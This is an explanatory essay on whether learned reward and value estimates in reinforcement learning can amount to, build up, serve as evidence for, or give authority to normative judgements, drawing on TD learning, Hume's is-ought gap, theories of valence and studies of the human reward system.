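# Can Learned Reward and Value Signals Ground Normative Judgement in Artificial Agents?

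## What are reward, value estimates and normative judgements?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn what to do by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. In most methods, the agent estimates how much reward it can still expect from its current situation and revises that estimate with experience. This research has produced programs that play Go, robots that learn to walk, and influential models of how animals learn.

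Philosophers and computer scientists have asked whether reward and value estimates have anything to do with judging that something is good or wrong, or what one ought to do. Some of the interest is practical. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe a research trend that treats moral good and evil as further goals to write into a reward function, and otherwise relies on standard training. They note that such work does not always make clear when an agent's behaviour counts as moral. The rest of the interest concerns minds in general. If people and animals also rely on learned estimates of reward, human evaluation might turn out to consist of such estimates. Engineers and moral philosophers mean different things by "good", "value" and "judgement", so these terms need to be defined first.

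### Reward and the estimate of reward to come

The agent is whatever learns and decides. Its environment is everything it cannot change at will, which often includes parts of its own body, such as a mobile robot's battery. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for example, at the far end of a corridor with a low battery), takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. The reward function is the rule that fixes how much reward each state or action yields. For example, the designers of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office might give it +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it, and 0 the rest of the time. The reward is the number, not the can, though people often blur the two in everyday speech.

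A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions in each state: with a low battery, for instance, recharge nine times in ten and otherwise keep searching. The agent's aim is to find the policy that brings in the most reward over the long run, and the usual way to make "the long run" precise is to discount. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards from now on, the discounted total is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

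where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that comes one step later counts as 9, and a steady income of 1 per step for ever adds up to 10. In a machine the designer usually picks γ, so a certain degree of patience goes into the agent before it has learned anything.

A value estimate is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, to expect from a state or an action. Reward and value estimates often differ. The philosopher Julia Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, illustrates this with a cup of coffee. Drinking the coffee may be worthwhile in itself, and so yield reward. Grinding the beans almost certainly is not, but it deserves a high value estimate because it is a necessary step in making the coffee. Haas adds that the estimate always presupposes a policy. If someone grinds the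 beans every morning but then leaves to answer email and never makes the coffee, an accurate value estimate for grinding would be low.

An agent can learn value estimates by waiting until an episode ends, adding up the rewards, and correcting each earlier estimate against the total. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead corrects each estimate before the final outcome is known, moving it towards the sum of the reward just received and the next estimate. Haas borrows an example from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, about a weather forecaster who each week predicts the chance of rain on Saturday. On Monday the forecaster puts it at 90 per cent and on Tuesday, with more information, at 60 per cent. A conventional learner has to wait for Saturday's weather to find out how far off Monday's forecast was, whereas a TD learner lowers its Monday forecast for similar weeks as soon as Tuesday's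 forecast is available.

In symbols, when the agent moves from state s to the next state s′ and receives reward r, it changes its estimate V(s) like this:

new V(s) = V(s) + α × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is the TD error, which is the reward received plus the discounted next estimate, minus the old estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of this error that the agent corrects in each update.

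Suppose the agent is at the grinder, where V(s) = 2. It makes the coffee, receives a reward of 0, and arrives at a state, a full cup on the table, whose estimate V(s′) is 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward plus the discounted next estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the TD error is 9 − 2 = 7. With a step size of 0.5, the agent adds half of that, 3.5, and the new V(s) is 5.5. The estimate has nearly tripled without any reward, because the state led to another with a high estimate. The next morning the error is 3.5 and the estimate rises to 7.25. If nothing else changes, it will approach 9, and the estimate for the state before it, at the cupboard where the beans are, will in time climb towards 8.1.

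The estimates thus depend on one another, and eventually something must yield actual reward, in this case drinking. Mathematicians have proved that TD learning converges on the true expected total for a fixed policy, provided that each state has a separate entry and step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. That total depends only on the reward function, the workings of the environment, the policy and the discount factor. An estimate can be mistaken about how much reward will follow, but nothing in the rule could mark it as mistaken about whether coffee is worth drinking.

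Value estimates can differ greatly depending on the policy they assume, even when the rewards are identical. In a standard demonstration, an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it picks its move at random one time in ten. One version of TD learning updates each estimate as though the agent will always make the best move from then on, and it learns to rank the short path along the edge highest. Another version takes the agent's random moves into account and ranks a longer path, well back from the edge, highest.

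Some systems that learn from reward use no value estimates. Evolutionary methods, for example, run many fixed policies, keep those that earn the most reward, and add random variations of them. An argument about value estimates therefore does not automatically apply to every system shaped by reward.

### Looking up, working out, and the critic

An agent that keeps value estimates can use them in two ways. A model-free agent looks up the stored estimate for each available action and takes the action with the highest. A model-based agent computes the estimates afresh from a model of what actions lead to. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, connects model-free choice with habit, as when someone presses a button because pressing it has brought rewards before. Her example of model-based choice is a chess player who searches through a tree of possible moves for the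 best sequence.

The difference between model-based and model-free learning shows up when the environment changes. Suppose a rat runs a maze in which every route has two forks and ends in a box. Turning left twice leads to a reward of 0, left then right to 4, right then left to 2, and right twice to 3. With enough practice, both a model-based and a model-free rat go left, then right. An experimenter then cuts the reward in the best box from 4 to 1 and puts the rat directly in that box so that it discovers the change. A model-based rat can work out on its next run that it should turn right at both forks and collect 3. A purely model-free rat has learned nothing new about the forks. Its stored value for turning left at the start is still 4, and it has to run the maze again, perhaps many times, before that value reflects the lower reward.

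Model-based choice looks more like deliberation because it predicts what an action will lead to and how much that outcome is worth, but it bases that worth on a record of how much reward each outcome has yielded. Both rats rank their options by expected reward, and they differ in when they calculate it.

Many artificial systems have an actor, which holds the policy, and a critic, which produces value estimates used to train the policy. A positive TD error means an action turned out better than the critic estimated, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. A negative error makes repetition less likely. The critic also uses the error to correct its own estimates. Neuroscientists have compared this error to short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons. The critic outputs an estimate of expected reward, which is less than its name may suggest. The policy is enough to determine behaviour,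 so a trained actor can keep acting with the critic switched off.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moral writers reason for a while about what is the case and then, without notice, start to speak of what ought to be. He asked them to explain this step, because he could not see how an "ought" could follow from claims about what is. *Normativity in Metaethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who is about to open another Dr Pepper and thinks, "I shouldn't drink another. I've had two already". Having had two is a fact about the drinker, but it does not by itself establish the "shouldn't", which guides action and concerns the drinker's reasons.

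A statement about expected reward appears to be descriptive, like a count of cans. "A third can will bring her six more units of reward" is true or false in the same way as a forecast of rain. A normative judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, right or wrong, fitting, or supported by reasons. Philosophers sort these judgements into families that work differently.

Evaluative judgements concern what is good or bad, better or worse, while deontic judgements concern what is required, permitted or forbidden. Knoks and Slavkovik, drawing on the philosopher Selim Berker, set out several differences between them. Goodness comes in degrees, but no act is slightly forbidden. There is neutral ground between good and bad, but none between right and wrong. An act is required exactly when omitting it is not permitted, so paying a debt is required if leaving it unpaid is not permitted.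 Good and bad are not related in this way, since it is not bad to leave one's nose unscratched, yet that does not make scratching it good. According to Berker's *Is There Anti-Fittingness?* (2024), the forbidden is whatever is not permitted, while the bad is the opposite of the good and not just its absence. For example, a pebble on a beach is not good for anyone, but that does not make it bad. A single number on a scale with zero in the middle outwardly resembles an evaluative judgement, though how well it can stand in for other kinds of judgement is contested.

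*The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting* (Berker, 2022) argues that "fitting", "apt", "warranted" and "appropriate" belong to a further family of normative terms, which has its own logic. Fittingness applies to responses. In an example from Knoks and Slavkovik, someone has to choose between buying a plane ticket and giving the money to Doctors Without Borders. A person who gives because people are dying gets things right, while one who gives because most of the doctors have brown eyes gets things wrong, even though both perform the same act with the same good results.

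Then there are reasons, the considerations that count for or against doing something. Reasons vary in strength and can outweigh one another. If you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and pass a drowning child on the way, the child's danger is a reason to stop and the promise is a reason to hurry on. The danger wins, and overall you are required to save the child. The promise remains a reason even so, which is why you will feel that you owe your friend an apology. Philosophers mark the difference by calling reasons contributory and the final verdict overall. Many of them take the notion of a reason to be basic and analyse the other families in terms of it, and some give that place to fittingness instead. (There are also judgements of virtue and vice, and of praise and blame, which Knoks and Slavkovik leave to one side.)

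All these words have a definite meaning only relative to a domain. The same act can be legally right, right in terms of self-interest, and morally wrong. Philosophers dispute whether there is also an "ought" that takes every domain into account and settles conflicts between them. Self-interest, or prudence, is especially relevant here because reinforcement learning textbooks often present reward as the agent's own good, and a reader can confuse "good for the agent" with "good".

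### Meeting a standard and judging by one

A clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong by the standard of the correct time, but the person looking at it supplies that standard and makes the judgement. Assessments of machines often have this form. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define a moral agent as anything capable of "morally qualifiable actions", meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. Knoks and Slavkovik recommend reading this definition as a stipulation. Even a crude device can harm or benefit people, so we can assess what it does on that basis and have every reason to design it to do more good than harm, whether or not it makes sense to hold it responsible. A reinforcement learner can easily be a moral agent in this sense without making moral judgements.

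To judge by a standard, an agent must at least rank its options by something itself, and the ranking must affect what it does. An agent's deliberative standard is whatever it ranks its options by when it chooses. Unlike a clock, a chess program that scores positions before it moves has such a standard. This may still be too little for judgement. We expect a person who judges that an act is wrong to be able to treat the verdict as open to correction, and usually to give some reason for it. A chess program can do neither with its scores.

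A TD learner is hard to place on this scale. The comparison that produces the TD error happens inside the agent, so no onlooker is needed to find the old estimate too low. But the training target, against which the agent's value estimates are corrected, usually depends ultimately on the reward function, and in a machine, a designer chose that function or how the machine would learn it.

Standards also differ in how much they matter. Howard and Laskowski (2023) compare your reasons not to move a pawn three spaces with your reasons not to drive after drinking. Both acts are incorrect by some standard, but only drunk driving is serious. Philosophers call the normativity of chess "merely formal" and that of drunk driving "robust" or "authoritative", and they disagree about what makes normativity robust. Anyone can make up a formal standard, and many things will then be correct or incorrect by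 it.

### Four things "ground" can mean

The question of whether learned reward and value signals can ground normative judgement is really at least four questions, because "ground" is ambiguous. The Dr Pepper drinker can illustrate all of them. Suppose she enjoyed two cans and so has a high value estimate for a third, but she also thinks she shouldn't have it.

One possibility is that the value estimate is itself a judgement. In that case, her high value estimate is the judgement that a third can would be good, and she holds two conflicting judgements. Haas defends a similar claim. She thinks a mind computes over representations of facts and also over representations of those facts as better or worse. Whether a value estimate is a representation of the second kind, or only a forecast of future numbers, depends on what it represents.

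Another is construction, where judgements are made from estimates that need not be judgements themselves. The drinker's "I shouldn't" might come from weighing her estimate for the taste against her estimates for a sleepless night and a dentist's bill, with help from memory, language and what her parents used to say. How far people's judgements actually form this way is largely a question for psychology and neuroscience, and introspection is a poor guide.

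Or the signals might be evidence for a judgement. A thermometer reading is neither a judgement nor part of one, but it is a good reason to believe that a child has a fever. Similarly, the drinker's history of enjoyment and stomach ache could give her evidential grounds for a belief about what is good for her. This evidence can mislead her, as when she enjoys a sweet drink that is bad for her. It must also be evidence of something other than itself, so this view requires that what is good for her does not simply consist in the signals.

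The most ambitious reading gives the signals authority, meaning that they make a judgement correct, or even binding. Knoks and Slavkovik show that correctness is easy to establish, since a reward function together with the instruction to maximise it gives a standard by which actions can be called good or right for the agent. For illustration, they take at face value the textbook picture of reward as the agent's self-interest. If the drinker's reward function favours a third can, then drinking it is correct by that function, as moving a pawn one space is correct in chess. But even a larger reward would not settle whether she ought to drink it, which is Hume's is-ought question again.

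Each of these claims needs its own argument. *Defining Normativity* (2025) distinguishes the normativity of thought and language from the normativity of facts and properties. Here, identity and construction are claims about the drinker's thinking, while evidence and authority are claims about how the signals bear on what is in fact good for her or required of her. One can accept any of the four and reject the rest. Value estimates could be judgements in the full sense and all be false, as a sincere bigot's judgements may be. They could be the raw material of all human morality and still have no authority, since the origin of a belief does not show that it is true. Pain could be excellent evidence of injury in a creature that never judges anything. And a company could set a reward function as the standard for its machines, as a federation sets the rules of chess, without anything inside the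 machines amounting to a judgement that the standard is good.

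## Is a value estimate a forecast of reward or an evaluation?

Whether a value estimate could itself be a judgement that something is good depends on what the estimate represents. On the most modest, deflationary reading, it is only a prediction of how much discounted reward will follow, and it is either accurate or not. An agent whose estimate for the coffee grinder is 9 has not judged grinding to be good or bad, just as a forecaster who gives a 60 per cent chance of rain has not judged rain to be good or bad.

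*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011), a paper on robot learning, makes the forecast reading precise. For any policy, each state and action has a correct expected total of future reward. The value function assigns these totals, and the agent's value estimates approximate them. One can grade the estimates by squaring their differences from the correct totals and averaging over states and actions. Researchers can rarely measure this error exactly, but an estimate is still true if it matches the correct total, and this definition of truth does not mention good or bad.

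### The same rule on a light sensor

The best support for the deflationary reading comes from replacing reward with another signal. Sutton and colleagues define a general value function, in which one can freely choose the policy, the signal to add up, when to stop counting, and a final amount to add at that point. In a game, the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If one instead counts 1 for every move and adds nothing at the end, the same method predicts how many moves the game has left. One can also change the stopping point, as a racer's spouse might by counting until the racer gets home for dinner instead of until the finish line.

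The TD error keeps its form. With c for the chosen signal, and leaving out the final amount, it is

c + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ may now vary from state to state and drops to 0 at the stopping point. Suppose a robot's estimate of the light to come is 4, its front light sensor then reads 0.6, and the estimate for its new position is 5. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.6 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.1, and the robot raises the old estimate by some fraction of that. The arithmetic is that of the coffee grinder, with light in place of reward. (The algorithm in *Horde* adds correction terms, which keep learning stable when the robot behaves by one policy and learns about another.)

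The team tried this on a mobile robot with many small learners, which they call demons. One demon predicted how many time steps the robot would take to reach a wall it was driving toward. Another learned to predict how long the robot, spinning on carpet, would take to stop. It adjusted its predictions when the team suspended the robot in the air, and again on a wooden floor. In a talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton describes a robot that learns thousands of such predictions at once, ten times a second, none of them about reward. Brains may do something similar. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman propose that dopamine neurons signal errors in sensory predictions as well as in predictions of reward.

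TD learning can predict the time left before a collision, but that prediction is not an evaluation. So learning a number by TD does not by itself make the number evaluative. Reward is mathematically one of many signals that TD learning can predict. If reward is special, that is because the agent acts to get it.

*Horde* offers a useful comparison between prediction demons and control demons. A prediction demon might learn whether the light sensor will give a high reading if the robot follows a wall to its end. Sutton and colleagues liken such knowledge to declarative facts. A control demon learns about the policy of always taking the action with the highest estimate. In one experiment, the robot wandered at random for about eight and a half hours in a pen with a bright light on one side. A control demon learned from the recorded data to estimate how much light each movement would bring. When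 the researchers then put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, and gave the demon control, the robot typically turned at once and drove to the light.

The estimates had no effect on the robot's movements until the handover, after which the same estimates determined every movement. If they are evaluations, that is because of how the robot uses them. A robot that always took the action with the lowest estimate would use the same numbers to avoid the light, so a high forecast of reward does not by itself count in favour of an action.

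A deflationist can answer that using a forecast does not change what it is about. Someone who takes an umbrella relies on the forecast of rain, and the evaluation lies in her wish to stay dry. But the robot has no wish apart from the rule that picks the highest estimate. If anything in the robot amounts to a simple preference for light, it is the estimates and the rule together. It seems reasonable to count them as one, since the robot uses them to rank its options.

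But a preference of this kind is only comparative. Suppose the designers of an agent that runs forever subtract 1 from every reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, every value estimate falls by 10, so an option valued at 4 is now valued at −6, and the fully trained agent behaves exactly as before. The negative value does not mean that the agent now finds the option bad. Estimates used in this way can express better and worse, but they cannot express good and bad unless something more fixes a neutral point.

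### Representing goodness or commanding more

Philosophers of mind face a similar question about valence, the positive or negative quality that makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant. In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, the view that valence represents things as good or bad. He thinks this representation is graded and doesn't require concepts. Many animals can see that one group of dots is larger than another without having a concept of number, and in his view a pleasant taste presents food as good in a similar way. By goodness he means adaptive value, roughly what helps a creature survive and reproduce.

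Carruthers's main argument rests on the theory that a signal in the brain represents what it carries information about, provided that the information explains why the signal has its role. Valence comes from quick appraisals of what a creature meets. Evolution has made some things welcome or unwelcome from the start, such as food in hunger or damage to the body. Other things acquire valence by association, as when someone who was sick after a chicken salad cannot bear the thought of chicken for weeks. A creature that chooses the option with the most positive valence does well only because valence tracks what is good or bad for it, and Carruthers concludes that this is what valence represents.

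*Values, Valence, and Alignment*, an online essay on an earlier paper by Carruthers, objects that he explains something simple by something more complicated. The essay proposes that the brain constructs what people value by adding up valence signals, though it only sketches an argument for this. Carruthers can reply that adaptive value is biological and existed before any creature valued anything. But if valence represents a contribution to survival, it represents a descriptive fact, and something can represent that kind of fact without favouring anything, as a table of vitamins does.

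Imperativists think commands fill this gap. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) compare "Ben is closing the door" with "Ben, close the door!" The statement is true or false, and a hearer accepts it by believing it, whereas the command is neither true nor false, and Ben accepts it by becoming motivated to act. In their view, a pleasant experience contains a command to get more of that same experience, and an unpleasant one contains a command to get less of it.

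Their main argument is about motivation. Seeing a red apple may lead you to reach for it, but only if you want an apple. A toothache motivates you without a separate desire, because its feeling bad fully explains why you want to be rid of it. They argue that a description could not do this alone, whereas a command has the function of directing someone to act.

Barlassina and Hayward think pain commands less of itself, rather than a change to the body part that hurts, partly because of how creatures learn. An animal with an injured ankle cannot know in advance what will help. It puts weight on the leg and feels pain, tries another gait, and later finds a better position to sleep in. No single instruction about ankles covers all this, but "less of this experience" does, and it leaves the animal to discover how. Similarly, a reward of −100 for falling off a cliff doesn't specify where a machine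 should walk. In *Loopy regulations*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) add that the pleasure of a morning coffee motivates another sip, which brings the pleasure back.

Carruthers replies that valence can motivate indirectly, by influencing the decisions that produce intentions. He also cites people who cannot stop looking at a gruesome accident. If negative valence were a command to have less of the experience, as imperativism holds, they should look away, whereas a signal that something is very bad would naturally hold their attention. His argument from brain anatomy is weaker. Valence signals mostly occur outside the areas that plan movements and maintain goals, but this is evidence against imperativism only if commands about experience must be located in those areas.

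Both sides cite a stroke patient whose report is vague enough to fit either theory. He felt no pain sensations in his left hand, yet a laser directed at it produced a "clearly unpleasant" feeling that he wanted to avoid. Barlassina and Hayward take this feeling to be a bare command with no descriptive content. Carruthers points out that the man located the feeling "somewhere between fingertip and shoulder", so something still seemed bad in a part of his body.

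On both theories, a forecast of reward is not enough for valence. Carruthers requires a signal whose role comes from tracking what is good or bad for the creature. Barlassina and Hayward require a command, and the robot's estimate of how long it will take to reach a wall doesn't contain one.

### What a TD error is about

The TD error is a better candidate for a command than the estimate, because it changes something. Shea (2012), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that in the brain it is a representation of another representation. A 2014 blog post of the same name illustrates the idea with a price tag. Remarking that the price is lower than last week is a metarepresentation because it concerns the tag's content, whereas remarking that the tag came out of a dot-matrix printer is not, because it concerns only the tag's form.

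Shea's test is whether a signal's correctness depends on the content of another representation. In the coffee example, the old estimate for the grinder was 2 and the TD error was 7. The error passes the test because it is correct only if the estimate was too low by 7. Shea also gives the signal an imperative content, which is to revise the estimate up or down in proportion to the error. Philosophers call representations that both describe and direct "pushmi-pullyu" representations. None of this requires concepts, so it could be true of rats and perhaps insects.

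Shea's argument shows that quite a simple learner can represent its own estimate of an amount as mistaken. The light-sensing robot's error of 1.1 passes the same test, although it concerns only light. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* extends the analysis to perception, where one level of a brain's model uses errors from the level below to correct its predictions. Metarepresentation therefore does not distinguish evaluating from forecasting. The imperative content is an instruction to the learning process to change a number, not a command to get more coffee.

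In a system with an actor and a critic, a positive prediction error also makes the actor more likely to repeat what it just did. Here the signal comes closer to meaning "more of this", again because of its effect on the agent.

### Butlin's conditions and four cases

In his May 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin asks what role a state must play to be a valenced experience, one that feels good or bad. He sets aside whether AI systems are conscious. He thinks evaluativists and imperativists can agree about this role while disagreeing about the experience's content.

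On Butlin's account, such a state must pick out something present or imagined, whether an action, a situation or a stimulus, and motivate an action that entails a stance towards it. Carrying on with an activity entails a stance in its favour, and backing away from a rearing cobra entails a stance against the cobra. The motivation can take effect at once or through learning, as when someone learns not to touch a bruise. Butlin contrasts this with a person who has taken a route so often that reaching a certain junction causes her to turn left. Turning left does not entail a stance for or against the junction. He tentatively adds that valenced experiences serve as inputs to further cognition rather than causing actions directly.

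The robot's prediction of a collision picks out a situation but doesn't motivate any action, so it doesn't count as an evaluation. Passing the prediction on for further processing wouldn't make it one. In *Horde*, one learner, called a demon, can learn what counts as being near an obstacle, and a second can use that estimate to predict whether following a wall will end near one, but both are still only forecasting.

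Butlin first considers a feedforward network, in which signals run once from input to output, during model-free training. The training procedure adjusts the network's connections in response to the reward only after the network has produced its output. Butlin argues that the reward cannot give the network an experience that evaluates the input, because it doesn't affect how the network processed that input. He assumes that any such experience would have to arise during this processing. A critic could question this assumption, because Butlin himself counts learning to repeat an action as a way of being motivated. If the training procedure is part of the system and works by TD errors, then the system contains a state that follows an action and makes the system more likely to repeat it.

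Butlin's argument does not apply to algorithm distillation, in which Laskin and colleagues train a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on records of other agents learning by reward. The trained transformer receives its own recent observations, actions and rewards as input, and can improve its choices without any change to its connections. A reward can therefore affect how the network processes what happens next. Butlin concludes only that his argument does not rule out experiences caused by reward in such a system.

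AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a value network to estimate how promising a board position is. When choosing a move, the program applies this network to positions it might reach, feeds the estimates into a longer search, and becomes more likely to make moves that lead to promising positions. The network thus evaluates imagined situations, which the program then pursues or avoids. The program needs neither rewards nor learning to do this during play. Butlin concludes more generally that many evaluative representations in AI are candidates for valenced experience. He sees no reason to require continued training, which leaves open whether language models that have stopped learning could qualify.

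Butlin is more doubtful about the deep Q-network, a program that estimates how much reward to expect from each available action and normally takes the action with the highest estimate. These estimates are the outputs of the whole evaluation process. He compares them to feelings of motivation, which he does not count as valenced experiences. His doubt rests on the condition he marked with a question mark, and it applies to the light-seeking robot too.

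AlphaGo's value network and the deep Q-network both forecast future success, but the two systems use the forecast differently. That difference may matter less for judgement than for feeling. Someone who concludes that she should leave a party has evaluated an action, even if the conclusion is the last step before she goes. Similarly, an estimate could come too late in the process to be a feeling and still be an evaluation of what to do.

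Another objection is that only living, self-maintaining systems have interests, so nothing can be good or bad for a machine. Butlin replies that animals have valenced experiences about matters outside their own upkeep, such as reproduction. Butlin also argues that conscious experience depends on what is inside a system, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes behind these experiences. The reply is less effective against Carruthers's evaluativism, because in that view what a signal represents depends partly on how it acquired its role, and a copy may not share that history. A can-collecting robot's estimates have their role because they track the reward its designers specified, which need not be good for the robot.

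### Must an evaluation be felt?

Butlin treats consciousness as an additional requirement because his subject is experiences that feel good or bad. An unconscious system could therefore meet all his other conditions. Whether such a system would evaluate anything depends on whether evaluation has to be felt.

Carruthers thinks that valence, at least, need not be conscious. People can learn to like or dislike things through stimuli that they never consciously notice. He also describes a proofreader who reads the word "island" and starts daydreaming about a Caribbean holiday. On his account, the word unconsciously activates memories, and their positive valence attracts her attention before she feels anything. Only then do the memories become conscious. Barlassina and Hayward cannot separate valence from experience so easily, because on their theory valence is a command to get more or less of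 an experience, and a machine without experiences would have nothing for the command to apply to.

A person can also judge that something is bad without feeling anything unpleasant. In an example that Barlassina uses against evaluativism, a man whose mouth is still numb sees in the mirror that his dentist has damaged his teeth. He knows that this is bad but feels nothing unpleasant. Barlassina and Hayward likewise contrast a trainee doctor, who finds a wound unpleasant to look at, with an expert who does not, though both see that it is a bad injury. Carruthers replies that these judgements involve concepts, while valence, as he understands it, does not. Valence makes something seem good or bad and so inclines a person to judge that it is, much as a stick in water looks bent whether or not the person believes it is. A value estimate that guides a search, as AlphaGo's does, might be a simple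 case of such seeming. To be a judgement, it would also have to be something that the program could accept or reject.

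## Do people and animals evaluate things by learned values?

If people also come to find things good or bad through learned estimates of reward, then learning its value estimates from reward cannot be what disqualifies a machine from judging, since the same objection would apply to people. The machine might still fail to judge anything for another reason, perhaps because it cannot reject its own estimates. Sharing this kind of learning with people would not show that it can judge, either. People need memory in order to judge, for example, but nobody concludes that a machine can judge because it has memory.

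Everyone in the debate accepts that the brains of people and animals learn from reward. They disagree about the empirical question of whether those brains also store estimates of how good things are and use them when choosing.

### Dopamine and the TD error

In the mid-1990s, researchers noticed that brief changes in the firing of nerve cells that release dopamine resemble TD errors. Suppose an animal hears a tone at unpredictable moments, and juice with a reward of 1 follows each time. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces a TD error of 1. With practice, the estimate for the tone rises to 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 − 1 = 0, while the tone, which the animal still can't predict, produces an error of 0.9 if the discount factor is 0.9. If the experimenter plays the tone but withholds the juice, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. A neuron that signals the TD error should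 therefore respond to the juice at first and later to the tone, and it should fire less than usual when expected juice doesn't arrive.

Haas reports that TD learning closely approximates how dopamine neurons fire, and she cites a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague for the discovery. The resulting theory, called the reward prediction error hypothesis, holds that one function of these neurons' short bursts of firing is to broadcast the TD error. The hypothesis allows the bursts to have other functions too, such as signalling errors in sensory prediction, as Gardner and colleagues propose.

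Recordings of dopamine neurons are better evidence of how a brain corrects its expectations than of what it does with them. A brain's expectations might have no effect on behaviour, as was true of the light-seeking robot's estimates at first.

The comparison with machines is also incomplete because no designer specifies an animal's reward. An animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain must somehow convert them into reward. Juechems and Summerfield, whom Haas quotes, call this the paradox of reward. Evolution may have built in the conversion for basics like food and water, and people may also generate reward by tracking how close they are to their own goals, such as getting married. Haas takes no position on this. If people set some of their own rewards, a human and a machine could learn by the same rule and still differ in who chose what counts as reward.

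### Valuation as selection

Haas argues from evidence of this kind that the mind is "fundamentally evaluative". She uses "valuation" for the process of attributing rewards and value estimates to sensations, objects, actions, feelings and moods, depending on the person's goals and situation. For example, coffee is worth having first thing in the morning for someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night when they hope to sleep. Valuation is also subpersonal, meaning that a mechanism inside the person carries it out routinely, much as the eyes adjust to the dark, whether or not the person forms any opinion about coffee. So valuation is not a judgement the person makes, although Haas thinks it very likely contributes to what people experience as valuable.

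Haas argues that the function of valuation is to select what to look at, what to remember and what to do, which a mind constantly has to do, and that it selects according to the rewards and value estimates it has assigned. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, a report on a seminar she gave, extends this to abstract things such as equality and justice, although most of the evidence concerns much simpler things.

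One of her main examples is binocular rivalry. When each eye sees a different image, people usually see the two images alternately, each for a few seconds. Wilbertz, van Slooten and Sterzer (2014), in *Reinforcement of perceptual inference*, tested whether money could influence which image people see. They used mirrors to show a rotating red grating to one eye and a rotating blue one to the other. They rewarded 37 volunteers for seeing just one of the two colours. While a volunteer was seeing that colour, there was a 50 per cent chance every two seconds that she would hear a coin fall and gain ten cents.

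Volunteers might claim to see the rewarded colour even when they did not, so the researchers did not rely on their reports. Small blurred patches appeared on the two gratings in turn, and volunteers pressed a key to show where each patch was. They could not see a patch on the grating that was then out of view, so their hits and misses showed which colour they were seeing. Few seemed aware of the study's aim. About two-thirds correctly guessed afterwards which colour had been rewarded, which was not clearly better than chance.

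Relative to the other colour, the rewarded colour stayed in view longer than it had during an earlier period without rewards. The effect was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations (one-sided p = 0.018). The difference between the colours' viewing times changed significantly, but neither time did on its own. In a second experiment, 34 volunteers lost money while seeing one of the colours, and that colour stayed in view for less time relative to the other. This helps to rule out the possibility that money simply makes a colour more striking. If it did, the punished colour should have stayed in view longer, as images that people had learned to fear did in earlier studies.

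*Learned value modulates the access to visual awareness during continuous flash suppression* lists other studies with similar effects, in which money improved visual sensitivity, attention and perceptual learning. Haas adds that predictive processing, the theory that the brain perceives by predicting its sensory input, did not predict the effect of reward on rivalry and cannot easily explain it afterwards.

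Reward can thus influence what people see without their choosing it, but this does not show that the brain ranks the two colours by stored estimates of their value. Wilbertz and colleagues compare their result to the law of effect, the principle that animals repeat what has had good consequences. A brain could follow that law without such estimates, just by becoming more likely to repeat whatever came before a reward.

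Haas also draws on evidence from disorders of the reward system. People are better at remembering to carry out a planned task when money depends on it. If this kind of memory relies on valuation, Parkinson's disease should impair it, because the disease damages the reward system. Most of the studies she cites found this impairment. But Parkinson's also disrupts planning and self-control more generally, which could explain the lapses instead.

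Haas's discussion of psychopathy is closer to morality. She suggests that people with psychopathic traits may have trouble predicting bad outcomes or learning from them, whereas a common account attributes psychopathy to a lack of empathy. If Haas is right, these people should also do badly at risky decisions about money, even when no one else could be harmed, and some studies of gambling tasks have found that they do.

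Haas deliberately limits her conclusion to what she calls the weaker thesis, that evaluation is very common in the mind and goes on alongside perceiving and reasoning. She compares this to the claim that lots of swans are white. Each new case of evaluation supports the thesis, and enough cases of mental selection without valuation would refute it.

Haas accepts neither of two stronger theses. The first is that all mental selection depends on valuation. A single counterexample would refute this, and she expects some because evolution leaves by-products that serve no purpose of their own. The second is that valuation comes first, so that people have the memories and beliefs they have because of their assessments of better and worse. Memory, for example, would be for recording what may be useful later, not the past as it was. Haas finds this thesis appealing but unfalsifiable, since one can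 redescribe almost any behaviour as maximising reward.

### One scale for every choice

The philosopher Chandra Sripada makes a broader claim about action, which he calls valuationism. According to the University of Oslo's abstract of his talk *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, agents always act on the basis of "value representations". These are roughly numerical representations of how good or bad each available response is, and an agent can have them without having concepts. Valuationism is an alternative to the usual philosophical view, which explains actions by beliefs and desires (she went to the kitchen because she wanted coffee and believed there was some).

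In that abstract, the representations are about goodness and badness. But in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, a talk mainly about praise and blame, Sripada describes them as predictions of future cumulative reward, which is the forecast reading. Evidence about choice will not easily decide between the two descriptions, because a forecast of reward and an impression of goodness could lead an agent to make the same choices. In the same talk, he also calls it an open empirical question whether humans are reinforcement learners at all.

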